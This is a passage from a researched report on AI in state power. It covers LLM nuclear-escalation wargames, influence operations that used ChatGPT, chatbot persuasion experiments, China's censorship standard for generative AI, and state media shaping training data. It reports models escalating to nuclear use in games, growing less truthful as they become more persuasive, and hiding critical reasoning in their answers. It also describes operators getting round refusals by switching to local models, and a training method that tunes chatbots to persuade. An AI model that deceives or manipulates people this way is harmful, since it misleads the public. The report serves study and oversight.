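Touchent then added an instruction to the English prompt about which language to reason in. Claude Sonnet 4.6's launch rate rose from 40% to 93% when it was told to do all its reasoning in English, and was 37% when it was told to reason in Japanese. The exact figures are uncertain because each condition had only 30 runs, but the instruction to reason in English changed the advice in about half the runs without mentioning war or ethics.

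Jensen and colleagues asked eight models for recommendations in 151 scenarios. They varied the country the model advised and sometimes added sentences about a threat to that country's survival and a possible nuclear strike. Each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In crises, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers.

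The average share was 31% when models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real doctrine, since some states rely on threats of early nuclear use. The added sentences changed a model's rate by at most about eight percentage points. Repeating a question often changed the answer. All five answers matched for only 43% of crisis prompts, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

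All three 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2. It used nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games and in at least 93% of runs under each of Touchent's main conditions, but recommended their use in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. The units differ, and a long game gives a model more chances to escalate than a single answer does, but much of the gap probably comes from the design of the tests. Payne and Touchent gave the model a contest to win, while Jensen and colleagues asked it to choose among policies.

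### Whether the games apply to a staff tool

The models in these simulations had a different job from a staff officer's. A planning tool drafts options for a commander, who can reject them, ask for others or consult an ally, and it doesn't have to be given a goal such as winning a fictional war by turn 20. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

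Jensen and colleagues accept much of this objection to their test. Their fixed options left out private signals, talks with allies and requests for more information, and they expect a model with its own instructions, documents and tools to behave differently from the model alone. They also tried letting models reject the listed options. In the arms control scenarios, models did so in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation in all 14. The design of Payne's games may therefore partly explain why models made no concessions in them.

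The objection is weaker if commanders tend to accept what software proposes. This tendency, which psychologists call automation bias, can lead people to act on bad advice or to miss a danger because the software raised no alert. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

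Kahn and colleagues tested whether future officers have the same weakness. In a May 2025 survey, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, tried to identify a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a nine-country study that used the same experiment. The cadets were less prone to over-reliance, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated.

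This is encouraging but limited, because cadets filling in a 12-minute survey for a little course credit are under less strain than a headquarters at war. Kahn and colleagues also cannot prove that military training caused the difference. Distrust of software can kill people too. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

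Human review probably protects well against a recommendation to launch a nuclear weapon, because a commander would notice it. It protects less well against omissions, because a commander may never learn that the software left out a negotiated pause or overlooked a legal constraint. Omissions were the most common failure in MA-Bench. For a staff tool, missing options and unsupported facts are more realistic dangers than a recommendation to launch a nuclear weapon.

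### How one false assumption spreads

Suppose the brigade's vehicles are on four ships, which all reach the port by the end of day 5. Each berth takes two days to unload a ship, and the drive to the river takes another day. An intelligence report mentions that engineers have reopened the port's second berth, but marks this as unconfirmed. The language model drafting the mission analysis writes that the port has two working berths, and nobody notices the change.

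1. **Mission analysis.** The second berth goes into the list of facts. Staff officers assign people to verify assumptions, but this is no longer labelled as one, so nobody calls the port.
2. **Courses of action.** Option A sends everything by sea. Option B also flies an advance party to the river with borrowed artillery. With two berths, the ships are empty by the end of day 9 and the brigade reaches the river on day 10, so both options look feasible.
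3. **Wargame.** The simulation uses the same list of facts, and shows the whole brigade in position on time.
4. **Comparison.** Option B uses scarce aircraft for no apparent gain. It scores lower, and the commander chooses option A.
5. **Orders.** The staff arranges fuel for a full brigade at the river and tells the unit now holding the line to leave on day 10.

The port actually has one working berth. The ships finish unloading on days 7, 9, 11 and 13, so half the vehicles are at the river on day 10 and the last arrive on day 14, after the unit that was holding the line has gone.

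Every calculation in the plan was correct for two berths. Asking the model for 20 more options would not have exposed the error, because they would all have used the same list, and the comparison eliminated the option that would have coped best. Models often make this kind of mistake. In the MA-Bench section on known facts, they made the listed errors in 44% of the cases where they could have.

An officer could catch the error by tracing each important fact back to its source sentence, which would still include the word "unconfirmed". The staff could also rerun the schedule without the doubtful berth, and the software would return day 14 within seconds.

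## Propaganda made with AI and how far it changes minds

Propaganda is communication that a state or other organisation spreads to win support for its aims, usually by selecting, slanting or inventing facts. An influence operation is an organised campaign to change what a chosen audience thinks or does. Many are covert, and the people behind them pose as ordinary citizens or run websites that look like local newspapers.

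Claims about AI and propaganda often confuse three quantities. Output is the number of posts, articles or conversations a campaign produces. Reach is the number of people who see them. The persuasion effect is the difference in agreement with the message, in percentage points, between those people and a control group that never saw it. Multiplying reach by the persuasion effect gives a rough count of the people persuaded. Extra output raises that count only if it reaches more people.

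### What operators ask models to do

Much of what is publicly known about AI in influence operations comes from the companies that sell access to AI models, because they can read what their customers type. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the most detailed case, which involved a ChatGPT user with ties to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025 this user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. Under the draft plan, fake accounts would post negative comments about her, people posing as foreign residents would email complaints to Japanese politicians, and other accounts would stir up anger over living costs and US tariffs. ChatGPT refused to help. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same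 campaign.

ChatGPT's refusal to help plan the campaign did not stop it. The user's other reports mention teams in one province trying out DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese models that anyone can download and run on their own machines. OpenAI could not confirm this, but the anti-Takaichi memes that its investigators later found online did not seem to come from ChatGPT.

Other operators used ChatGPT mainly to write and translate. People connected to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, typed prompts in Russian and received posts in Russian, English and Spanish. A single prompt could produce a batch of comments for several accounts with no declared link to Rybar, so one person could look like several strangers who agreed. One of these users also asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for an election-interference team, apparently in Africa. The user's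 most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched these proposals.

Another user, probably in Russia, wrote long articles on African politics that praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States. Many carried the byline of Dr Manuel Godsin, a scholar who does not appear to exist. The user sometimes asked for text without em-dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. One Ghanaian site published an article with garbled sentences because someone had removed the dashes after it was written.

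A later threat report, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), describes two more campaigns that probably originated in China. A social media team at a private company with provincial governments as clients probably ran the first. The team posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. It asked ChatGPT for comic strips based on genuine local reporting about the power market, and fake accounts posted them with links to real news stories. It also asked for code to automate logins on several platforms, and for help with internal reports on how to build believable Facebook accounts and keep spares in case of a ban.

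The second group asked ChatGPT for cartoons attacking US tariffs, with instructions to draw only President Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. It also asked for large numbers of short comments in English, Italian, Japanese and traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan. One user called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform.

OpenAI has a stake in these stories because its business depends on data centres, and because a related set of fake accounts falsely claimed that the company had lost its users' data. Its screenshots support the description of the posts, but outsiders cannot verify much of the attribution.

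### How many people saw the posts

The table shows what OpenAI could establish about output and audience. The figures for the Chinese police campaigns come partly from the user's own reports, which OpenAI could not fully check.

| Campaign | Known output | Observed audience |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese campaign against Takaichi, 2025 | Memes, videos and comments; platforms removed almost 200 accounts in the first few days | At most 4 views for any of the videos found on YouTube and 108 for any meme on Pixiv |
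| Wider work of the same Chinese unit | More than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms | Fewer than 150 posts with over 300 shares or comments |
| Rybar-linked comments on X | Seven posts from one prompt, six of them traced | Between 57 and over 150,000 views per post |
| Articles on African politics | 53 articles under the Godsin byline, plus Facebook pages | About 3,000 followers for one page; several African news sites ran the articles |
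| Two China-origin campaigns on US technology, reported in 2026 | Comments, comic strips and cartoons | Little or no engagement for most posts |

The Rybar posts are close to a natural experiment because they all came from one prompt and so should have been similar in quality. The most popular post, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 2,600 times as many views as the least popular, from an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that follower numbers probably mattered more than the use of AI.

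OpenAI rated the African campaign as the one that spread furthest. Its Facebook pages did badly, but real news sites published its articles, so it reached the audiences those sites already had.

### Harassment of critics abroad

View counts are a poor measure of a campaign aimed at one person. A user with ties to Chinese law enforcement described more than 100 tactics for identifying, pressuring and silencing critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. Operators circulated a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian with photographs of a gravestone. They also claimed to have built a website that exposed the personal details of over 20 dissidents.

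They claimed to have written abusive replies to Hui Bo, a critic who posts on X, provoked him into arguing back, and then filed thousands of complaints about what he wrote. By late November 2025, X had restricted his account, and a search for his name brought up impostors. OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints caused the restriction.

Some of the harassment took place offline. Once, according to the user, operators posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that their public statements had broken the law. In another case, officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, photographed the posters, and circulated the pictures as if local people were responsible.

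This evidence suggests that AI plays a supporting role. The user mentioned models for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, and AI-generated screenshots used as false evidence in complaints. But one report claimed that a single province had 300 human operators, and most of the tactics need people who know the target. Commercial safeguards also had some effect. OpenAI's models refused to produce personal attacks when the operators of the data-centre campaign asked for insults against Li Ying, a dissident better known as Teacher Li.

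The user claimed that some critics had posted less or given up. Li and Hui were still active at the end of November 2025, but nobody can count the people who saw what happened to them and decided to keep quiet.

### A Russian site before and after AI

Threat reports seldom show what AI added, because nobody knows what the same operators would have produced without it. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, found a case with a clear before and after. DC Weekly belonged to a Russian influence operation and posed as an American news site, with invented journalists. Until September 2023 its operators copied articles from outlets such as RT and The Gateway Pundit, changing little beyond the name of the source. On 20 September they switched to using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media.

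The researchers could date the switch because the site stopped copying articles word for word and began publishing some of the model's notes by mistake. One note described the article's tone as cynical about the US government and NATO. Others included a score for a news story's importance, so the operators were probably using AI to choose articles as well as rewrite them.

Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Daily output after the switch to AI was 2.4 times what it had been in the busier part of the earlier period. The researchers left the two months just before the switch out of the baseline because the operators had slowed down then, and including them would have exaggerated the gain. They could not rule out other changes inside the operation, such as extra staff.

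To see whether quality had suffered, the researchers tested ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period on 880 American adults. Both sets raised agreement with the articles' main claims. The older articles did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

The researchers also concluded that AI had broadened the site's coverage. Average entropy per article, which is zero when an article covers a single topic and rises as it spreads across several, went from 0.29 to 0.45. This measures the mix of topics within each article, so it is only indirect evidence about the range of the whole site. The Hamas attack on Israel also changed the news less than three weeks after the switch, so AI may not account for all of the increase.

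Wack and colleagues did not measure how many people read DC Weekly, so their study cannot show whether AI won the site more readers. The site's best-known success was a false story that Ukraine's President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, which tens of thousands of people repeated on social media, including members of the US Congress. That story was one of about a dozen carefully crafted inventions. AI made it easier to disguise the site as a real news outlet by rewriting large amounts of news, which served mainly to make the invented stories look credible.

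### Governments as customers

Some companies build AI propaganda systems for sale. In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University analysed documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describing software that profiles individuals and writes material for lifelike fake accounts. GoLaxy disputed the researchers' account. The documents are better evidence of the company's ambitions than of its results, since a product description does not show how many people the product persuaded.

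Democracies have looked for similar tools. The news site The Intercept has reported on procurement papers in which US special operations forces sought technology to create convincing online personas and AI to influence foreign audiences. Like the Chinese military tenders, these papers are evidence that the military wanted such tools, but they don't show that it used them.

### Experiments with written propaganda

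Experiments measure the effect directly by controlling who sees a message. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that compared GPT-3's writing with real propaganda. It was run on 8,221 American adults in December 2021, when GPT-3 was still a leading model. The researchers took six articles from covert campaigns that probably served Iran or Russia. For each article, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating the main point, plus three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style, and asked it to write its own versions.

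Among people who had not read an article, 24.4% agreed with its main claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read a GPT-3 version. Two of the 18 GPT-3 articles did not convey that claim. Without them, agreement among GPT-3 readers rose to 45.6%, and the remaining difference from the original propaganda could have been due to chance.

Goldstein and colleagues also report 52.7% agreement for a propagandist who edits the prompts and publishes only the best of three articles on each topic. This figure is probably too high, because they used the survey results to pick the best articles, while a real propagandist would have to guess or pay for a survey.

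The choice of claims may partly explain why one short article produced a jump as large as 19 percentage points. One article claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border, and probably few readers already had a settled opinion about that. Readers also answered immediately after reading, when many of them knew nothing else about the subject.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

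Later experiments tested conversations instead of articles. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 British adults to discuss political issues with language models. Each participant rated their agreement with a policy position on a 100-point scale, talked to a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. An effect of 10 points in this design means that average agreement was 10 points higher than in the control group, not that one person in ten changed sides.

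Conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message, by 41% with GPT-4o and by 52% with the larger GPT-4.5. Most of the state-linked campaigns that OpenAI has described still post fixed text and images, so they use the less persuasive method.

The most effective instruction was to argue with facts and evidence, which produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers simply told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values was less effective than that simple instruction. Giving the model personal details about the listener added less than half a point on average, which casts some doubt on the common fear that AI will persuade by tailoring a message to each voter's psychology.

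Training for persuasion also made the chatbots more persuasive. The researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model, a reward model, to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's views. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for open models, whose weights are public, and about 0.6 for commercial ones. For comparison, the researchers estimated that ten times as much training compute would add about 1.6 points.

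The reward model raised the persuasive effect of a version of Llama small enough to run on a good laptop from about 6 points to about 9. That put it level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger system. A state that wants a persuasive chatbot may therefore not need its own frontier system, but it would need a free model, a large stock of recorded conversations, and a way to tell whether the people in them changed their minds. This makes propaganda a weak reason for a government to pay for the most advanced AI, at least if the aim is ordinary political persuasion.

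The models' claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings matched those of professionals fairly well, rated 81% of the models' factual claims as more accurate than not. When the researchers told GPT-4o's March 2025 version to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have an effect of 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

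Lying does not seem to make AI models more persuasive. When the researchers told one large Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but did not persuade people any better. A more likely explanation for the false claims is that a model pushed to produce many facts runs short of accurate ones. If so, false claims are a side effect that a government trying to convince people might tolerate, but they would be a more serious problem for one that wanted to keep its credibility.

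### AI against expert humans

A chatbot that moves opinion by 10 points is a new kind of power only if people can't already do the same. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six commercial models with human persuaders in typed conversations. The people they tried to persuade were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The table shows how much each group changed agreement with ten British policy positions, relative to people who chatted about something non-political.

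| Persuader | Preparation | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, with a tool built on the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
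| AI limited to human length and speed | – | About 10 |
| AI without limits | – | 13 to 14 |

The debaters had good reasons to try to be persuasive. They chose the issues themselves, the best could win £1,000, and they earned more for each conversation if they came closer to being as persuasive as the AI. The coaching tool showed them their old conversations and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but the improvement in persuasion was too small to distinguish from chance.

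AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. Debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Because the limit changed length, speed and the number of claims together, the experiment cannot show which of them produced the advantage.

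The listeners were bad at noticing errors. Their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims in the conversation. They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

In a separate test, listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

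The contest favoured the AI in some ways. It took place by text between strangers, and the human persuaders could not paste in prepared material or type while they waited for a reply. A trusted friend, or a politician in a room full of supporters, might do much better. An earlier study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), found chatbots no more persuasive than videos in two surveys with 10,417 Americans. The videos were first a teacher's three-minute personal story and then real campaign adverts. The chatbots ran on older Claude models and typically wrote only about 260 to 280 words per conversation, fewer than in one average message in the 2026 contest.

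Most of the effect also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the listeners for their opinions again. AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could be zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after four and a half months. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect had survived for one month. One conversation can have a small lasting effect, but people running a campaign would have to keep talking to their audience to keep its opinions changed. Nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

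The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, supported the 2026 work and does not allow the researchers to share most of the transcripts. This is partly to protect privacy and partly because transcripts labelled with each listener's change of mind are what someone would need to train a more persuasive AI.

### From the experiment to the street

Participants in these studies were paid to read what appeared on the screen and respond to it. Outside a survey, a propagandist has to find an audience first, and Chen and colleagues tested how hard that is. They placed adverts on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot about politics, and one version offered $1 for doing so. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid offer, 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

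If a government secretly bought the same advert and 10 million people in another country saw it, the advert would lead to about 88,000 conversations at that rate. In the researchers' first survey, a conversation raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points immediately, and the increase was about 5 points five weeks later. If the increase then faded as quickly as the average ratings did in the 2026 follow-up, about 2 points would remain after ten months.

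| Method and time of measurement | People reached | Effect, in percentage points | Net gain in supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, immediately | 88,000 | 13 | About 11,000 |
| Chatbot, after five weeks | 88,000 | 5 | About 4,400 |
| Chatbot, after ten months | 88,000 | 2 | About 1,800 |
| Video advert, after about five weeks | 10,000,000 | 0.05 | 5,000 |

The last row uses Chen and colleagues' deliberately low estimate for an advert that viewers cannot skip. The advert's effect on each viewer is a hundredth of the chatbot's, but it gains slightly more supporters because everyone in the audience sees it. A gain of 4,400 could decide a close local election, though it is only 0.04% of the people who saw the invitation to chat.

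The example favors the chatbot because it assumes that people who answer an advert are as easy to persuade as paid survey participants. Chen and colleagues' transcripts suggest they are not. The same assumption supports their estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter and a video advert $100. They assumed that the chatbot would have its full survey effect but that the advert would have only 1% of its survey effect, the lowest guess among the 12 experts they asked. With the median guess of 14%, the advert would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, less than the chatbot.

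Tappin, who worked on both Hackenburg studies, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) that a message's impact on a population depends on how many people see it as well as on its effect per person. The evidence here fits his title, since the unlimited AI was about three times as persuasive as ordinary people, while one of two posts from the same Rybar prompt got thousands of times as many views as the other.

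Lack of trust makes it even harder to reach people. A new account with a dozen followers has no credibility, and platforms often delete it before it gains any. This is why the operators of the data-centre campaign wrote reports about building daily-life personas on Facebook, and why others sent articles to established news sites. Distrust may do more to stop people from clicking and sharing propaganda than to keep it from persuading those who read it. Only 38.7% of Goldstein and colleagues' respondents found the original propaganda trustworthy, yet reading it nearly doubled agreement with its claims. Labels on AI-written messages may not help much either, since disclosing the use of AI made no measurable difference in Chen and colleagues' first survey.

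The small audiences in the published cases could be misleading, because those cases are a biased sample, probably weighted towards clumsy campaigns. OpenAI can catch only people who use its own models, and investigators often depend on mistakes like the notes that DC Weekly published. A careful team with a locally run Chinese model and old, well-followed accounts might never appear in a threat report. The scale of undetected campaigns is therefore uncertain, but that uncertainty is not evidence that any succeeded. Neither OpenAI nor Wack and colleagues document a campaign that measurably moved public opinion.

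Some operators may not be trying very hard to persuade anyone. The Chinese police user spent much of their time with ChatGPT on status reports that counted posts, platforms and accounts. A unit whose superiors reward it for volume has a strong reason to use AI to produce more posts, whether or not anyone reads them. A government that only wants to make its critics harder to hear can also benefit from flooding a discussion with irrelevant posts, and the number of posts then matters more than their quality.

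A government that could influence a chatbot people already use would largely solve the problem of reaching an audience. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics, and they start those conversations themselves. A state that shaped the answers, through censorship rules or its own texts in the training data, would not need fake accounts or adverts.

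## Control of what citizens can read, ask and say

At home, a government can license the companies that run search engines, social networks and chatbots, and punish those that disobey. This lets it remove or hide content, monitor individuals and public opinion, and shape the answers that AI models give.

### What a language model adds

Keyword filters cost little but make many mistakes. A filter that blocks "June 4", the date of the Tiananmen Square killings in 1989, also blocks an invitation to a birthday party on that date. It misses "May 35th", which Chinese internet users write instead. A human censor would judge both correctly, but people read slowly. If a platform receives 10 million posts a day and each takes ten seconds to read, it needs about 3,500 censors working eight-hour shifts. At 250 tokens per post, a language model would process 2.5 billion tokens a day, which would cost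 $250 at an assumed price of ten cents per million.

Chinese companies already use software that classifies text by its meaning. After a campaign in 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, reported that firms such as 360 had improved this software to block politically sensitive and pornographic content more accurately. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) quotes the report.

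Accuracy matters more when the state is looking for people instead of posts. Suppose protest organisers wrote 1,000 of the 10 million posts, and a model catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Only 950 of the roughly 101,000 flagged posts are from organisers. The platform can delete them all with little harm to the state, but police who visited every author would waste about 99 visits in 100. They could have a model reread the flagged posts alongside each author's history, which should remove many of the errors, though a state that mainly wants people to feel watched might not bother.

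Chatbot answers are harder to control than social media posts because they don't exist until someone asks a question. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* contrasts a language model's unpredictable text with social media posts and search results. A censor has to influence the model as well as check what it writes. If this works, the censorship is harder to notice than a deleted post, because each user sees a complete answer and has nothing to compare it with.

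### China's rules for generative AI

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the regulator before the public can use it. The regulator counted 238 services that completed this filing in 2024. As with social media, companies do the censoring and the regulator audits them.

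*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, a forerunner of the current national standard, required providers to submit a safety assessment when they filed. The current standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. National standards of this class are formally voluntary, but this one supports the compulsory filing process. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft the standard.

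The standard lists 31 risks. Most, such as discrimination, defamation and breaches of privacy, would be familiar to regulators elsewhere, but the list starts with subversion, harm to the national image and separatism. The table shows how a developer would meet the main requirements.

| Stage | What the developer does | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing sources | Samples each source before and after collecting it | Illegal or "unhealthy" material makes up no more than 5% of the source |
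| Filtering training data | Removes such material with keywords, classifiers and manual checks | 96% of a manual sample is acceptable, and 98% of an automated one |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model on reviewed safety examples, then retests it with risky questions | None |
| Testing answers | Asks at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more | 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
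| Testing refusals | Asks at least 300 questions the model should refuse and 300 it should answer | The model refuses at least 95% of the forbidden questions and at most 5% of the permitted ones |

The 90% test applies to the model's raw output, so a developer cannot pass it just by adding a filter. Filters are an extra layer of control. If a user asks about a banned protest, a classifier can block the question before it reaches the model. If the question gets through, the fine-tuned model should refuse or give a safe answer, and another filter can delete an unsafe one.

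A model that refused every political question would fail the refusal test. The permitted questions must cover China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", so the developer has to train the model to discuss these subjects without producing forbidden content.

Written pass marks don't show how strictly officials apply them. The editors of the English translation, at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that officials can enforce the stricter requirements while Chinese companies compete so hard and update models so quickly. There is some evidence of enforcement, though. The regulator said that during the 2025 campaign, the developer BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and tightened its rules for collecting web pages.

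### Monitoring people through their questions

People tell chatbots things they would not post in public, so a record of their questions could be more revealing than their social media accounts. The Chinese standard requires providers to scan what users type, with keywords, classifiers or other means, and to suspend service to people who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy material. Providers must also employ monitoring staff, in numbers that match the size of the service.

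Running a model on a phone or laptop may not avoid this. For models that a provider installs on a device, the standard requires a keyword library for checking the output, and safety logs that the provider can upload or export.

The penalty in these clauses is suspension of the service, not arrest. The clauses don't show what the police do with the records, and there is little direct evidence of police use. The best example is the user with ties to Chinese law enforcement, described earlier, who told ChatGPT about using AI models to monitor and profile critics. Democracies have the same technical means, and American suppliers and officials have argued over contract terms on domestic surveillance.

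### What Chinese models refuse and get wrong

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, mostly in both Chinese and English. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually, and events that censors had removed from social media. They asked each model each question in about 100 separate conversations.

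When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Pan and Xu counted only short replies containing phrases such as "I cannot", so these rates leave out longer evasions. They caught some of those by checking whether an answer conveyed the key facts. DeepSeek failed this check completely about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models tested. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

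Pan and Xu tested whether Chinese models refuse more often because they are weaker, or because they learned from Chinese text that contains little about these events. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, which suggests that the training text matters, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger than the gap between languages. That larger gap shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive questions, which would be odd if the Chinese models were just worse at answering.

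ChatGLM refused least among the Chinese models and was the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect. Its academic origins could also explain its lower refusal rate, and Pan and Xu say their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals. The models are also old, with most dating from 2023 and the newest from early 2025.

Refusal rates miss much censorship. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared DeepSeek's answers with the reasoning it writes before answering. The researchers found few outright refusals but substantial differences between the two, especially for prompts that mentioned the Chinese government or urged people to act. They concluded that DeepSeek removed critical language and substituted official framing. The refusal test rewards this behaviour, though the study came out before the standard took effect.

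Western and Russian models censor political information, as Chinese ones do. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from all three groups about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. In every group they found some censorship, either "hard" (a refusal or an error message, for example) or "soft" (leaving out or playing down important facts). Most of it was tailored to the provider's home audience. Companies have their own reasons to avoid lawsuits and scandals, so an omission is not always a government's doing.

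Users may not realise that a question is political. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because nearby rocks carry an inscription praising Mao Zedong.

### State text in training data

A government can also influence models that it doesn't regulate, because governments publish a lot of the web text that developers train them on. State media are usually free to read, while many independent newspapers charge. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced this influence in six linked studies.

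Researchers searched CulturaX, a public training dataset, for documents that shared long sequences of words with about 730,000 Chinese articles that the state had scripted or selected for a Communist Party app. They found more than 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the dataset's Chinese-language portion. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. For some political leaders and institutions, up to 24% of the documents mentioning them matched. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the copied text in place.

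Commercial developers keep their training data secret, so the researchers gave the developers' models the first ten words of distinctive state phrases. The models completed between 3% and 10% of the phrases, which suggests that the training data included them.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, an open model, on three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar subjects, and ordinary web text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model in almost 80% of comparisons. The other sets had smaller effects. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country.

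Llama 2 had previously been trained on little Chinese text, so it was probably easier to influence than a current commercial model, and the researchers therefore looked for the same pattern in commercial systems. They asked GPT-3.5 questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and English, translated the answers into one language, and had nine assistants choose the more favourable answer in each pair without knowing which was which. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75% of the time, but only about half the time for questions not about China. An AI judge found the same pattern in GPT-4o and two Claude models, and on real questions from users.

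Waight and colleagues then tested models on 37 countries, each with at least 70% of the speakers of one language. In countries with less press freedom, models tended to give more favorable answers about the government in the national language than in English. Other differences between countries could contribute to this correlation. I think the retraining experiment makes state media the most likely main cause in the Chinese case, though it cannot show how much of the slant in commercial models comes from state text.

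Small languages are more exposed to state influence because they have less independent text to offset state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles and estimates that state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data for Uyghur, a minority language in western China.

Waight and colleagues think this influence has been unintentional so far, and Fortune (2026) reports that neither their work nor other recent research on American models shows deliberate manipulation by Beijing. The finding still gives governments a reason to try to influence models on purpose.

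### Russian sites written for chatbots

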